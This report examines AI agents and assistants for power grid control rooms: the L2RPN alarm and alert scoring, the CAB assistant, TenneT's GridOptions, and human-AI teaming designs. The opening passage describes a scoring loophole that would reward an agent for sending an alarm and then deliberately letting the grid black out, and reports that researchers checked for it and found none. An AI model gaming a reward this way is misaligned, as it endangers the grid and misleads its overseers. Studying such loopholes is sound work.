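These rules created a loophole, because a blackout with a perfect alarm earned the same alarm score as no blackout at all. An agent might have learned to send an alarm and then let the grid fail at the right time. Marot and colleagues looked for this behavior in the two best agents and found no sign of it.

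### What the winners managed

The two best agents, from the teams Xd_silly and SupremaciaChina, each completed 16 of the 24 weeks. Xd_silly's agent sent a valid alarm before five of its eight blackouts, and SupremaciaChina's did so before four of its eight.

They were much worse at identifying the right area. The published scores imply that only one of those nine alarms got location credit. Picking one of the three areas at random should do better, although some of the alarms may have named several areas at once, which earns no location credit in Grid2Op's code.

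Xd_silly's agent also sent many alarms for each useful one. It averaged 0.63 alarms a day over the roughly 130 simulated days it kept the grid running, which makes around 80 alarms for five blackouts with a valid warning. Some of the other alarms may have been sensible because the agent faced real trouble and then got out of it, but an operator would have had to look into all of them.

Xd_silly's agent used a neural network to quickly predict how actions would change the load on each line. It used these predictions to search through sequences of up to four actions, then checked the most promising ones in the simulator. It sent an alarm only if no sequence relieved the overload. SupremaciaChina's agent used rules and simulation to choose one action at a time from a list of effective ones. To decide when to send an alarm, it used both rules about overloads and disconnected lines and a learned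 model that estimated how appropriate an alarm would be.

In one January scenario, SupremaciaChina's agent used its last alarm more than an hour before it failed, too early to count, and had no budget for another. Xd_silly's agent got through the same evening with four actions. It failed only 19 steps before the end of the week and had saved enough budget to send an alarm 20 minutes beforehand.

Marot and colleagues then tested whether simple rules could produce good alarms. Their first rule sent an alarm whenever one line was out of service and another was overloaded. They attached it to two agents and ran each through 24 month-long scenarios, all of which ended in blackouts. The rule gave a successful alarm in 14 scenarios with an agent that never acted, and in only 10 with an expert agent that searched for remedies by simulation. A rule that also simulated the loss of each line the opponent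 could disconnect raised these figures to 21 and 13.

The rule worked better for the agent that did nothing because that agent's failures were easy to foresee. If a grid is overloaded and nobody acts, a blackout will probably follow. The expert agent solved the easy problems itself, so the rule raised unnecessary alarms about those and missed the more complicated failures. This suggests that as agents improve, their remaining failures will be harder to predict, which is a problem for human oversight. Marot and colleagues think that agents will have to learn when to send alarms, and conclude that even the winners were not yet trustworthy enough.

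### When a warning is worth sending

An agent should send a warning when the expected benefit is greater than the cost of the operator's attention. Let p be the probability that the agent will fail without help, L the cost of the failure, and C the cost of interrupting the operator, including the other work they have to put aside. If a warned operator always prevents the failure, the agent should warn when

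p × L > C.

Suppose a failure costs €100,000 and an interruption costs €1,000. The agent should warn whenever the probability of failure is above 1%. But if the operator can prevent only half of the failures, a warning saves half as much on average, and the threshold rises to 2%. The right threshold therefore depends on how much the operator can do with a warning, as well as on the agent and the grid.

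The rule also needs a well-calibrated probability. An agent is well calibrated if, among all the cases where it estimates a 3% risk, about 3% end in failure. Take 1,000 situations in which the true risk is 3%, and assume that operators prevent every failure they are warned about. Warning every time costs €1 million and prevents 30 failures, which would have cost €3 million. If the agent wrongly estimates the risk at 0.5%, it sends no warnings and the TSO loses the €3 million. If instead the true risk is 0.5% and the agent estimates 3%, it sends 1,000 warnings at a cost of €1 million to prevent five failures, which would have cost €500,000. Operators who find that 995 out of 1,000 warnings were unnecessary may also start to ignore them and so prevent even fewer failures.

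With an attention budget, C changes over time. It is very low when the budget is full, because the budget cannot grow further. It is high for the last alarm, because using it may leave the agent with none for the next 16 hours. Under the 2021 rules, a perfect alarm before a blackout scored 300 points more than no alarm, so using the last one on a 10% risk gains at most 30 points on average. If the agent expects a 25% risk that evening, it should wait, because the same alarm would then gain up to 75.

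### Alerts in the Paris-region edition

The 2021 task depended partly on luck, because many blackouts followed soon after the opponent disconnected a line, and no agent could know when that would happen. In 2023, RTE and the Île-de-France region, which includes Paris, ran another edition. Agents instead had to send an alert if they might be unable to cope with a line failure in the next hour, according to Artelys' *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024), a white paper by a consultancy that took part. This is closer to how operators think under the N-1 rule.

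Grid2Op judges these alerts only after the opponent disconnects a line. It checks whether the agent had already sent an alert for that line, and whether a blackout follows within the hour. The default points for training an agent are:

| | Blackout within the hour | No blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Alert for that line | +2 | −1 |
| No alert | −10 | +1 |

If the probability of a blackout after losing the line is p, sending an alert scores 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 points on average, and sending no alert scores −10p + (1 − p) = 1 − 11p. The two averages are equal when p = 1/7, so an agent trained with this scoring should send an alert whenever the risk is above about 14%.

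Unlike in 2021, an agent now loses points directly for a false alert, but only if the opponent attacks the line in question. The agent can therefore keep alerts open for many lines without losing points for those that aren't attacked. In a control room, every open alert would take some of the operator's attention. Grid2Op includes an example agent from 2023 that simulates the loss of each of these lines and sends alerts for the worst cases. This only requires ranking the lines, whereas applying the 14% threshold requires estimating a probability.

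The scoring code in Grid2Op (2023) gives a weight of 60% to operation, 25% to alerts and 15% to the use of renewable power. Artelys reports these results for the top three:

| Team | Total | Operation | Renewables | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artelys | 64.96 | 61.52 | 85.1 | 61.13 |
| Second | 64.11 | 61.93 | 98.1 | 48.97 |
| Third | 60.82 | 59.44 | 90.14 | 46.55 |

Artelys came first in this table because of its alerts. The second team did slightly better at running the grid and much better at using renewable power. However, Van der Sar and colleagues name another team, LJN, as the winner and put Artelys second.

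A separate track tested whether agents trained on a simple simulator could cope with a more realistic one. Artelys' score fell from 66.24 to 61.74, then rose to 63.29 after some retraining. These results are encouraging for the agent's actions, but this track did not score alerts. On an unfamiliar grid, an agent can still choose good actions while becoming less accurate at predicting its own failures. A TSO would need to know whether this had happened before relying on the agent's warnings.

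### How well learned agents run larger grids

Learned agents can do very well on a small grid. Van der Sar and colleagues report that Subramanian and colleagues' agent completed 96.5% of its week-long scenarios on the 14-node network. In 2023, the third-placed team reported completing 140 of 208 test scenarios (67%) on the 118-substation grid. The two results are not directly comparable because the larger grid also had an opponent and much more wind and solar power. The 2023 results are also three years old.

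The main difficulty is still the number of possible actions. The 2022 grid has more than 70,000 switching actions at substations alone, according to the 2025 paper *Think Twice, Act Once*. The team that won in 2022 adapted AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself and searches ahead through possible moves. The team first cut the list to 2,000 actions by brute force. Its agent used redispatch only when switching at substations was not enough, and the developers reported that this reduced redispatch by 60% on average.

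The runners-up in 2022 relied on search instead of learning. The second-placed team searched through 314 switching actions and used conventional optimisation for redispatch. It had also tried reinforcement learning but got no better results. The third-placed team tested 1,000 randomly chosen combinations of line switching and redispatch at each step. A good short list and a fast simulator evidently account for much of what these agents can do. A short list also makes oversight easier, which the competitions did not score, because operators could study a few hundred actions in advance, which would be impossible with 70,000.

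Researchers are still trying to improve the learned part of these agents. *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2025) spreads control over several agents. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) builds knowledge of physics into the learning, and *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) returns to the AlphaZero approach. Better control would leave fewer blackouts to warn about, but the rule-based tests from 2021 are a reason to measure the warnings separately from the control.

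### An operator made of numbers

No operator received the alarms in the 2021 competition. An alarm reduced the budget but did not affect the simulated grid, where the agent kept operating alone until it failed or the week ended. The competition could therefore measure whether a blackout followed an alarm within the right period, but not whether a person could have prevented the blackout.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2021 design as preventing operators from falling out of the loop. That is its purpose, but the competition involved no operators, so it cannot show that the design works. The choice of 35 minutes is also an assumption. An alarm 15 minutes before a blackout still earned 36 points, although an operator who has not been following the grid may need all 15 minutes to catch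 up.

The budget is also a crude model of attention. It refills at the same rate at night, during a storm and in the middle of another emergency. Marot and colleagues argue that useful warnings should build the operator's trust and useless ones should reduce it, but each warning uses 1 point of their budget whether or not it is useful. The warnings also carry little information. A 2021 alarm specified an area and a 2023 alert specified a line, with no cause, deadline or suggested action. Someone would have to add nearly everything the operator needs to turn such a warning into a task on a hypervision screen. Artelys considers the interface between agent and operator probably the most important work left before such agents can be used in a control room.

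Alarms would be harder to score with a real operator. The competition counts an alarm as good if a blackout follows it. In a control room, a good alarm lets the operator prevent the blackout, so the same rule would count it as a false alarm. To tell the two apart, the TSO would have to simulate what would have happened without the operator's action.

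## The CAB project: one assistant for grid operators, pilots and railway supervisors

The agents in the L2RPN competitions sent their alarms to a scoring program. During the same years, RTE worked on an assistant for people as part of the Cockpit and Bidirectional Assistant (CAB) project, where Marot and colleagues planned to develop their proposal. CAB began in July 2020 and was planned to last four years. IRT SystemX, a French research institute for digital engineering, ran it with RTE, the railway company SNCF, the aircraft maker Dassault Aviation and the telecoms company Orange.

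At the launch, IRT SystemX (2020) named the main research problems: how to represent and rank knowledge, make recommendations relevant, explain them, and adapt them to each operator's expertise. According to IRT SystemX's *Providing support in augmented decision making for complex steering systems*, RTE wanted an assistant for its control rooms that would keep learning, take account of how critical the situation is, and make shift handovers easier.

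### Four jobs, one platform

The partners wanted a single platform that each company could adapt at low cost. Their staff do different jobs, but all watch a complicated system, diagnose problems and choose a response under time pressure. *Cooperation between a human traffic manager and an AI assistant*, a paper on railway control, describes how several disturbances at once add to mental load and make biased decisions more likely, a burden that grid operators also face.

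*Combining User Centered Design and System Engineering* (Amokrane-Ferka, Rousseaux and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team looked for what the settings had in common. Each company studied its own operators through observation, interviews and documents, and the team then held one workshop per setting. The team replaced the companies' jargon with shared terms, such as "event" for what RTE calls a constraint and Dassault Aviation calls a failure. It also defined twelve general scenarios for how the assistant could help.

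By 2024, the team had developed only one of the twelve scenarios, event management. The event is an overload on the grid, a disruption caused by an unwell passenger on the railway, an engine failure in the aircraft, and a failed application at Orange. This was a sensible place to start because all four companies need it, but it postponed work on much of what makes grid operation difficult. The operator with two forecast incidents at 7:00, for example, had to compare deadlines for problems that had not happened yet. CAB's separate scenarios for anticipating events and for managing several at once were among the eleven not yet developed.

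The companies can share the screen, the records and the software that handles communication, but each has to supply its own model for recommendations, because a model trained to switch substations can't help a pilot with a failed engine. Each also has to supply a simulator or live data. For RTE, a generic platform therefore solves part of the interface problem but makes no progress beyond the competitions on finding good grid actions.

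### A potential overload, step by step

Amokrane-Ferka and colleagues divide the assistant into ten modules. The table below applies each module to the example of the three lines from the coast to the city. The modules' functions come from the paper, but the details of the example are illustrative. In the example, it is 14:00, and the forecast shows the flow passing 1,000 MW at 18:00.

| Module | Its job | In the example |
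|---|---|---|
| Parameter | Stores the settings for a session | The operator's area and preferences |
| Context | Collects and analyses data about the situation | Flows, wind forecast and maintenance schedule |
| Diagnosis | Rates how serious an event is | After 18:00, losing one line would overload the other two |
| Workload estimation | Estimates the operator's mental load from physiological signals | The operator is busy with another problem |
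| Communication | Handles all exchanges, by voice, text or other means | Presents the event and receives the operator's request |
| Recommendation | Proposes several solutions, using machine learning | Start a power plant, or prepare a switching action |
| Knowledge | Answers questions, using an ontology (a formal description of concepts and how they relate) | Which maintenance work affects nearby lines |
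| History | Saves events, data and everything the operator or assistant does | The options shown and the one chosen |
| Capitalisation | Identifies and stores new knowledge | A remedy that the assistant had not proposed |
| Learning | Trains the recommendation algorithms further | Adds this case to the training data |

In CAB, the data came from a simulator instead of the real grid. When the event appears on the screen, the operator can open it and ask for help, and the assistant then shows several recommendations to compare. Here the operator must decide by 16:00 whether to use the costly plant, but can wait until a line fails to use the cheap switching action.

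The operator can apply one of these or propose another solution, such as asking a maintenance crew to return a nearby line to service before 18:00. Being able to propose a solution matters for oversight because the assistant's list may not include the right remedy.

### What operators changed

The team took the event scenario back to operators in each setting, who approved most of the functions and corrected others. Their comments led the team to make the design more specific, for example by splitting the analysis of context into time and place, and by separating procedure recommendations from solution recommendations.

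Four more workshops, again one per setting, covered the content of the screen. The team showed operators a bare mock-up divided into four zones and asked what each should contain. The functions identified in these sessions require four kinds of content: events that the operator can open, the context, a timeline, and recommendations that the operator can request, compare and apply. A grid operator who had used OperatorFabric would find the events and the timeline familiar, while the recommendations are the main addition.

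In the last round, the same participants met in person to try interactive mock-ups filled with data from their own field. Designers then turned the approved elements into graphics for the programmers. Amokrane-Ferka and colleagues credit these repeated rounds with keeping the system close to what operators need.

*Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room* uses similar scenarios and calls them a "sketch of use" that can expose designers' assumptions before anyone writes the software. For example, an operator can object that nobody works that way. But the designers also write the recommendations in a mock-up, so participants never have to deal with a bad one that looks convincing, or with repeated false alarms during a shift. The workshops are good evidence that operators found the functions relevant, but they provide little evidence about whether operators would make better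 decisions with them.

### Waiting for the operator to ask

After the workshops about the screen, the team decided that the operator would start exchanges by asking the assistant for recommendations and information about the context. This is narrower than RTE's original proposal, in which either side could start an exchange and the assistant could challenge the operator's plan.

The rule gives operators a chance to think before they see an answer. Someone who opens an event and asks for help has at least noticed the problem, and may already have a remedy in mind to compare with the assistant's. That should reduce anchoring, unless operators get into the habit of asking straight away. The rule also keeps the assistant from adding to the interruptions operators face. Those who know what to do can ignore the assistant, which spares them the extra checking that made performance worse in the study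 Bainbridge reported.

The drawback appears when the operator misses a problem. The assistant can still announce an event, but a busy operator may overlook or underestimate the announcement. If the operator in the example opens the event at 16:10, it is too late to use the power plant, which the assistant could have recommended two hours earlier. The Ohio operator who assumed that no alarms meant no problems would have had no reason to ask an assistant anything.

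Experienced operators run a different risk. They may recognise a familiar overload and apply the usual remedy without consulting the assistant, when maintenance elsewhere has made that remedy unsafe. A louder alert would not help, because they have already noticed the overload. They need the assistant to warn them, without being asked, that the remedy is unsafe.

To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose that 100 events a year need a decision by a deadline, that operators open 95 of them in time, and that recommendations improve one decision in ten. An assistant that waits for operators to open an event would improve nine or ten decisions but do nothing about the five missed events. An assistant that pushes a recommendation for every event might get those five handled in time, but it would also interrupt operators 95 times about problems they were already handling.

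A compromise would be to interrupt operators only when nobody has opened an event and the deadline for deciding is close, for example at 15:40 for the power plant. Operators would then get five interruptions a year instead of 100, and would still see no recommendation until they asked for one. The history module already saves what operators do, so the software should be able to tell whether anyone has opened the event. The interruption would have to come early enough for operators to compare the options, and 20 minutes may be too little for someone who has not been following that part of the grid.

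Workload estimates could help the assistant time the information it gives operators. IRT SystemX wanted the assistant to adapt the flow of information to the operator's mental load, which is hard to judge from behaviour alone, according to RTE's proposal. Physiological signals may give a better estimate, but they cannot determine whether the assistant should interrupt a busy operator.

As with any task list, none of this helps if the software fails to detect the event. A later platform built around CAB's software does include an alarm function, according to AI4REALNET (2026), the European project developing it.

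### Learning from choices, and from the reasons behind them

In CAB, "bidirectional" also refers to learning. Amokrane-Ferka and colleagues want the assistant and the operator to learn from each other. Several of the ten modules help the assistant learn by saving decisions and using them for training. None is meant specifically to teach the operator, although operators may learn by comparing recommendations.

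Operators' choices are ambiguous training data because they can depend on how the assistant orders its suggestions. Suppose the assistant always lists redispatch first, and operators choose it 70% of the time partly because it is at the top. If the team retrains the model on those choices, the model's own ordering will make redispatch even more prominent. A solution the operator came up with is more informative because the assistant did not suggest it.

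Even then, the record may contain the action but not the reason for it. An operator might reject a switching action because a circuit breaker at that substation has been unreliable all week. A model trained on the decision alone could learn to avoid switching there even after a crew has repaired the breaker.

*Creating StoryLines* (Sahel, Mackay and Marot, 2023) describes a participatory study, connected with the project, that investigated those reasons. The researchers worked with French grid operators for two years to understand their needs and design a tool with them. They combined this with a more theoretical approach, which derives design features from general ideas about how people interact with technology.

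The study focused on the handover between shifts, when operators already explain the state of the grid and what they expect to happen next. Much of that information would otherwise be lost. The study produced StoryLines, an interactive timeline where operators can gather information from their tools, record reminders and leave details for the next shift.

For example, an operator going off shift at 14:00 might note that they held off starting the power plant because the latest wind forecast looked unreliable, and add a reminder to check again at 15:30. The next operator knows that the decision is still open and when to return to it. Without the note, they couldn't tell whether a colleague had judged the plant unnecessary or nobody had thought about it.

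The note is also useful to an assistant because it records the reason for a decision. The researchers wanted this kind of data on how operators decide, and the handover is a clever place to collect it because operators have their own motive for writing things down. An assistant that asked them to justify every action would add work at the busiest moments.

Notes for a colleague have limits as training data because people leave out what they expect the colleague to know, which the assistant may not know. As a design study, *Creating StoryLines* leaves open whether a model that learned from such notes would make better recommendations. It also describes how strict control room security, limited access to operators and the confidentiality of much of the data make this research difficult. Sahel continued with the subject in a doctoral thesis, *Participatory design to support power grid operators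 in control rooms* (2024).

### InteractiveAI and the missing evaluation

When Amokrane-Ferka and colleagues described the project in 2024, the final prototype was still under development, and an evaluation with operators was the next step. The parts of the two-way design had reached very different stages:

| Part of the design | State in 2024 | What operators had tried |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for, comparing and choosing recommendations, or proposing a solution | Designed in detail, with a prototype in development | Mock-ups |
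| Retraining on operators' choices | A module in the architecture | No trial reported |
| Estimating workload from physiological signals | A module in the architecture | No trial reported |
| Anticipating events and managing several at once | Scenarios defined but not developed | No trial reported |
| Operators learning from the assistant | An aim without a module of its own | No trial reported |

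The software has since been released as an open-source platform called InteractiveAI. IRT SystemX's *Revolutionizing the supervision and control of critical systems* (2025) reports eight scientific papers from the project and four technology transfers, to RTE, Orange, the railway-simulation group Flatland and the company EnliteAI. In support of hypervision, Leyli-abadi and colleagues cite a 2024 preprint on this line of work, *Framework for human and AI-assistant bidirectional interaction applied to industrial system operations*, by Amokrane-Ferka, Marot, Meddeb and colleagues.

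The transfers suggest that other organisations consider the platform worth building on. IRT SystemX reports no results from operators using the finished prototype, so it is unknown whether they noticed problems sooner, chose better remedies or rejected bad advice. A trial could also test the rule about waiting. One group of operators would get help only on request and another would get a prompt when a deadline was near, with both groups facing an event that is easy to miss.

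AI4REALNET now maintains its own copy of the code. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, AI4REALNET has written protocols for measuring workload, trust and user experience through InteractiveAI.

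## TenneT's GridOptions tool: from one-way advice to two-way planning

TenneT's GridOptions has a narrower purpose than the CAB assistant, which was designed for four industries. It proposes switching actions to prevent the next day's congestion on one part of the Dutch grid, and TenneT has given it to its operators. Its developers describe it as one of the first AI-based decision-support tools in a TSO's control room. Similar software is spreading. Britain's system operator, NESO, counted 13 TSOs in Europe, Asia and the United States with tools for optimising switching that were partly developed and in operation.

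### A congested part of the Dutch grid

Viebahn, Kop and colleagues explain in *GridOptions Tool* (2024) why TenneT wanted the tool. Congestion had forced TenneT to refuse new or larger connections in a growing number of regions and to postpone maintenance, yet it was still paying more for redispatch. The tool's first version covers part of the 110 kV grid where land is relatively cheap and developers want to connect many solar parks. Power flows there increasingly depend on local generation, so operators see patterns that are new to them.

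Operators can rearrange nine substations in the area. They can split a substation in two by opening a busbar coupler, the switch that joins two busbars. Every evening, operators use forecasts to check whether the grid will stay within its limits the next day. GridOptions supports this check, and it is acceptable for the computation to take an hour.

A plan in GridOptions sets the arrangement of the nine substations for each time step of the day. The software tries to keep five things low:

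- the load on lines while all equipment is working
- the load after the loss of any single element
- the number of times in the day that operators have to switch
- the number of open couplers, with a maximum of three at once
- the amount of switching needed to get from one arrangement to the next

Voltage is not on the list, though Viebahn and colleagues name it as a possible addition.

### From every arrangement to about 25 plans

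GridOptions starts by discarding any permitted arrangement in which a single failure would cut off part of the grid. It then calculates the flows for every remaining arrangement at every time step, with and without each failure. To do this quickly, it uses the "DC approximation", a simplified model that ignores losses and differences in voltage.

The software then looks for arrangements that stay within the limits for long stretches, so that operators would not have to switch often. It first picks the one that is safe for longest. Then it finds the time step covered by the fewest chosen arrangements, adds a long-lasting arrangement that covers it, and repeats the process from there. Viebahn and colleagues call this "Tetris selection".

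Next, the software joins arrangements into plans. Keeping the same arrangement for another hour involves no switching but may mean a higher load, while changing it may lower the load. The software gives each step a cost:

cost = w₁ × load + w₂ × switching + w₃ × open couplers + …

The weights w₁, w₂, … set how much each objective matters. For any set of weights, a standard shortest-path method finds the sequence with the lowest weighted total from the first hour to the last. No single set is correct, so the software tries many random sets and keeps several of the plans with the lowest totals for each. It also adds every arrangement that could stay in place all day.

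This produces too many plans to read, so the software groups them by the substations they use. From each group, it keeps the best plan for each objective, the best plan on average and a few plans with the least switching. About 20 to 30 plans remain, and TenneT's usual simulator recalculates their flows with the full physical model.

This approach is a form of quality-diversity optimisation, which searches for good solutions of different kinds rather than a single best one. In GridOptions, the kinds depend mainly on which substations a plan uses.

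GridOptions has no learned policy, which is an advantage for oversight because each plan can be traced to explicit rules and scores. Its developers still call it AI, in a broader sense, and suggest using machine learning to speed it up.

### Why one best plan may not be enough

Suppose that tomorrow's forecast shows an overload and the software finds these plans. The numbers are invented.

| Plan | Substations used | Highest load after a failure | Times operators must switch |
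|---|---|---|---|
| A | North, East and South | 84% | 5 |
| B | North | 93% | 1 |
| C | East | 97% | 1 |
| Leave the grid alone | None | 118% | 0 |

An optimiser that shows only one plan has to combine the last two columns into a single score, such as the load plus w points for each time operators must switch. Plan A then scores 84 + 5w and plan B scores 93 + w. The lowest score wins, so the optimiser picks A if w is below 2.25 and B if it is above. The choice therefore depends on whether avoiding one round of switching is worth 2.25 percentage points of load. An operator who expects a quiet day might choose A, while one who expects to be busy might prefer B.

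Plan C never ranks first, because it needs as much switching as B and leaves a higher load, so it scores four points worse than B whatever the weight. But if a maintenance crew is working at North and nobody can switch there, C is the only remaining plan that keeps the load below 100%. An optimiser without information about the crew would have discarded C. GridOptions could keep it, because C belongs to a different group of substations.

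Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, studied how many such choices there were on a real, highly congested day on part of the Dutch grid, using four objectives close to those of GridOptions. Within set limits on switching and open couplers, they looked for every plan for which no alternative was better on one objective and at least as good on the rest. They found almost 164 million such plans but only 83 different combinations of scores, with about two million plans per combination on average. An operator therefore cannot tell from scores alone how plans differ.

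Groeneveld and colleagues also tried an evolutionary algorithm, which improves plans through random changes and selection. It found only 9 of the 83 combinations, and none of its plans kept the load below 100% after every failure. The exact method found such plans, including some that changed the arrangement only once during the day. An operator who saw only the evolutionary algorithm's list might have concluded that switching could not solve the problem and paid for redispatch instead.

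This comparison did not include GridOptions, so it does not show how complete the GridOptions list is. The tool chooses weights at random and could miss good plans, because that method is sure to find the best ones only with a very large number of samples.

Elia Group, which owns TSOs in Belgium and Germany, applies the same idea with a different definition of diversity. In *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites*, Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut (2026) sort candidates into 552 cells by how far they depart from the normal grid, measured by the numbers of disconnected lines, split substations and moved connections. A candidate competes only with others in its cell, so a drastic option that relieves more congestion cannot displace a cautious one.

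Planners at two TSOs are testing this software. They usually have about 45 minutes in Germany and less than 30 in Belgium to choose switching actions, so Westerbeck and colleagues limit the computation to 15 minutes, which leaves time for human review. In one test, 133 candidates passed the check with the full physical model. A person could not study that many in the time left, so software still has to shorten the list.

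### What TenneT put in the control room

The first version that operators received had a fixed shortlist of plans, which was simpler than the method behind the tool. Calculating new plans every evening could take too long, and operators would have had to understand an unfamiliar set each day before using any of them.

Each day, the software recalculates how the shortlisted plans would perform under the new forecast. A separate search for better plans uses data from past days. The developers go over new plans with the operators before adding them, perhaps once a month.

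The shortlist makes oversight easier, since operators can study the plans in advance, but it loses some of the benefit of optimisation. It may lack the right plan for an unusual day, when operators would most need help.

Viebahn and colleagues report that fairly simple plans often reduce the load on congested lines by 10–20%. A line at 120% of its limit would drop to 96–108%, so switching would sometimes make redispatch unnecessary and sometimes only reduce it. On one day, switching two substations in the morning would have removed the forecast overloads in all but one time step. The researchers also say the proposed plans did significantly better than the plans operators often consider, but do not show the comparison.

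These figures are calculated loads. The developers left a detailed analysis of many congested days to a separate article and do not report how much redispatch TenneT avoided or how often operators carried out a proposed plan.

### Evidence for and against each option

GridOptions' developers call the tool a form of "evaluative AI", a term from Miller (2023). In *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, a master's thesis based on work at TenneT, Koster (2025) writes that Miller criticises systems that recommend an answer and then justify it, because people often ignore the justification or trust the answer blindly. An evaluative system instead gives evidence for and against several options, and the person weighs it.

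The GridOptions dashboard does this with a table. For each plan and hour, the table shows the highest load with and without a failure, the number of substations to change and the number of open couplers. Yellow and red mark values above warning thresholds. In the invented example, the low load is evidence for plan A and the five rounds of switching are evidence against it. Operators can open a plan to see the load on each line or a diagram of the switches that would change.

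This matches Miller's idea only in part. The evidence covers what the software calculates, so a crew at North would not count against plan B unless someone had entered that information. Operators using the first version also could not enter their own plan and ask for evidence about it, though Viebahn and colleagues list interactive calculation as a possible extension. Operators can over-rely on a list too, if they assume it contains every plan worth considering.

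### Testing the tool with its users

In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) tested GridOptions in the control room with all eight senior operators who used it. CAB's design papers left this kind of user test for later. Each operator answered questions about trust in AI and then worked through 11 small tasks, while the researchers noted whether they succeeded alone, needed help or failed.

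Three of the eight operators took part in a second round. The researchers chose two who had done very well in the first round, so that unfamiliarity with the tool would not affect the results. They also chose one who had done less well. The three operators carried out a few broader tasks in their own way while being recorded, then filled in standard questionnaires on workload and usability.

| Measure | Operators | Score out of 100 |
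|---|---|---|
| Success in the 11 tasks | 8 | 90 |
| Trust and acceptance | 8 | 69.2 |
| Usability | 3 | 91.7 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 3 | 0 |
| Match with the steps the designers expected | 3 | 100 |
| Similarity between operators | 3 | 99.3 |

None of the operators failed a task. Four completed everything without help, two asked a question about the substation drawings at the end, and two needed help more often. As a group, they had little experience with AI tools and were neutral about relying on them, but thought AI could support their work. The lowest of the positive usability ratings was for how well the tool was integrated, which got 3 or 4 out of 5.

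In the recordings, operators began with the forecast for an unchanged grid, found the congested hours, and checked which equipment was overloaded and by how much. They added the proposed plans to the table only after deciding that they needed a remedy. As in CAB's design, they examined the problem before seeing any solutions.

Operators sometimes skipped the last step, opening the drawing of the switches, because they already knew which switches a plan would change. This is reasonable when the plan is familiar, but if GridOptions began to offer new plans every day, the same habit could lead operators to approve switching they had not looked at.

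Some of the near-perfect scores are not very informative. Operators had few ways to depart from the expected steps, because after choosing the data they could only open different views of it. A workload score of zero suggests that the tasks were easy and the session calm. It also leaves no room for a later version to improve, which is a drawback in a study meant to provide a baseline.

More importantly, the test did not include a bad plan, so it shows that operators could use GridOptions, but not that they would notice if it was wrong. Viebahn and colleagues suggest testing this and trying the tool under stress. Researchers could, for example, add a plan that looks good on the dashboard but depends on a substation where a crew is working, and count how many operators reject it.

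### Faster calculations and a new interface

TenneT has since replaced some of the software behind its security checks. According to LF Energy's *Grid Security at Scale* (2026), a system called ReFlow went into production in March 2026 and runs standard checks at least ten times faster than the old one, in seconds instead of minutes. TenneT is also developing an interface called Nexus, which would give operators a single view of security and congestion. Nexus could address the complaint about integration, but LF Energy does not mention GridOptions by name, so it is unclear whether Nexus will include it.

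In *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (2026), Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos describe GridOptions as a tool that gives operators information and recommendations but takes no input from them. The paper sets out how operators could help shape the plans.

Hypervision is meant to show the right information to the right person at the right time. In his thesis, Koster argues for two-way planning because what counts as right often becomes clear only afterwards. He concludes that software should summarise and prioritise information, while operators decide what to look into and keep access to the underlying data.

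### Six levels of control

The design began with two sessions in TenneT's control room, in which senior and regional operators thought aloud as they worked. The way they made decisions depended strongly on how much time they had and how far they could trust the forecast. Operators have the most time when the forecast is least certain.

To plan who should do what, Koster and colleagues used the Joint Control Framework, which Lundberg and Johansson published in 2021. The framework breaks joint work into moments when a person or a machine perceives something, decides or acts. Designers place each moment on a chart with time on the horizontal axis and six levels of abstraction on the vertical axis. The examples below are invented.

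| Level | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 6. Frames | What kind of situation this is | Congestion caused by uncertain wind |
| 5. Goals | What the operator wants to achieve | A backup plan for the evening |
| 4. Values | Measures and trade-offs | A lower load in return for more switching |
| 3. Generic | A type of plan that operators can reuse | Splitting the North substation |
| 2. Implementation | A specific plan and its practical limits | Splitting North at 15:00, when staff are available |
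| 1. Physical | The location and state of equipment | The coupler at North is closed |

In their evaluation, Viebahn and colleagues had used the framework to compare what operators did with what the designers expected. In the new design, the framework also shows what the researchers leave to people. None of the AI's steps goes above level 4. The AI calculates, compares and recommends, while the operator decides what kind of problem they are facing and what to aim for.

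That keeps the most important judgements with the operator, but it gives the AI no way to flag one that may be wrong. If an operator prepares for congestion when a voltage problem is the greater danger, nothing in the design prompts the AI to warn them.

### Three patterns for three time frames

Koster and colleagues designed a different pattern of interaction for each time frame.

| | Real time | Intraday | Day ahead |
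|---|---|---|---|
| Situation | An unexpected outage | Congestion forecast for later in the day | Forecasts that disagree |
| Uncertainty | Low | Medium | High |
| What the operator does | Narrows the search | Fixes part of a plan and asks for more | Chooses forecasts and looks for plans that suit several |
| What the AI does | Searches fast | Searches within the operator's limits | Searches under each forecast and tests plans across them |
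| Result | One plan to carry out now | A plan in stages | Groups of plans, with no need to commit yet |

In the real-time pattern, the AI reports an outage and a serious breach of the safety limits. The operator looks at the existing plans for this failure, then asks the AI to check them against the loss of a second element. To get a quick answer, the operator restricts the search to one region and to less than five minutes. In the three-line example, the operator has 15 minutes to decide on the switching, so this would leave about ten to read the results and give the command.

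Koster cites research in which people relied more on AI suggestions when they had little time, so over-reliance is a particular risk here. Limiting the search to a region also assumes the operator has picked the right one.

The day-ahead pattern starts with four forecasts that all show congestion, but in different places and with different severity. The operator picks two, and the AI looks for plans for each forecast. The operator then has the AI test the plans from one forecast against the other.

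Suppose plan X keeps the highest load at 92% if the day is windy but lets it reach 108% if it is sunny. Plan Y does the opposite, and plan Z reaches 97% either way. A search under either forecast alone would rank Z second, but Z is the only plan that is safe in both cases. Once the operator has found such a plan, they can wait and watch how the forecast develops.

### The intraday pattern, step by step

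The intraday pattern involves the most back-and-forth. Suppose it is 10:00, congestion is forecast from 16:00, and the wind may turn out stronger than expected. The steps below follow the published design, but the numbers are invented.

1. **The AI reports the problem.** If operators do nothing, a failure in the evening would load one line to 118%. Because the forecast is uncertain, the operator decides to build a plan in stages.
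2. **The operator fixes one substation.** Nearly all the effective plans split North in the same way. The operator adopts that as a starting point, and asks what a change at a second substation would add.
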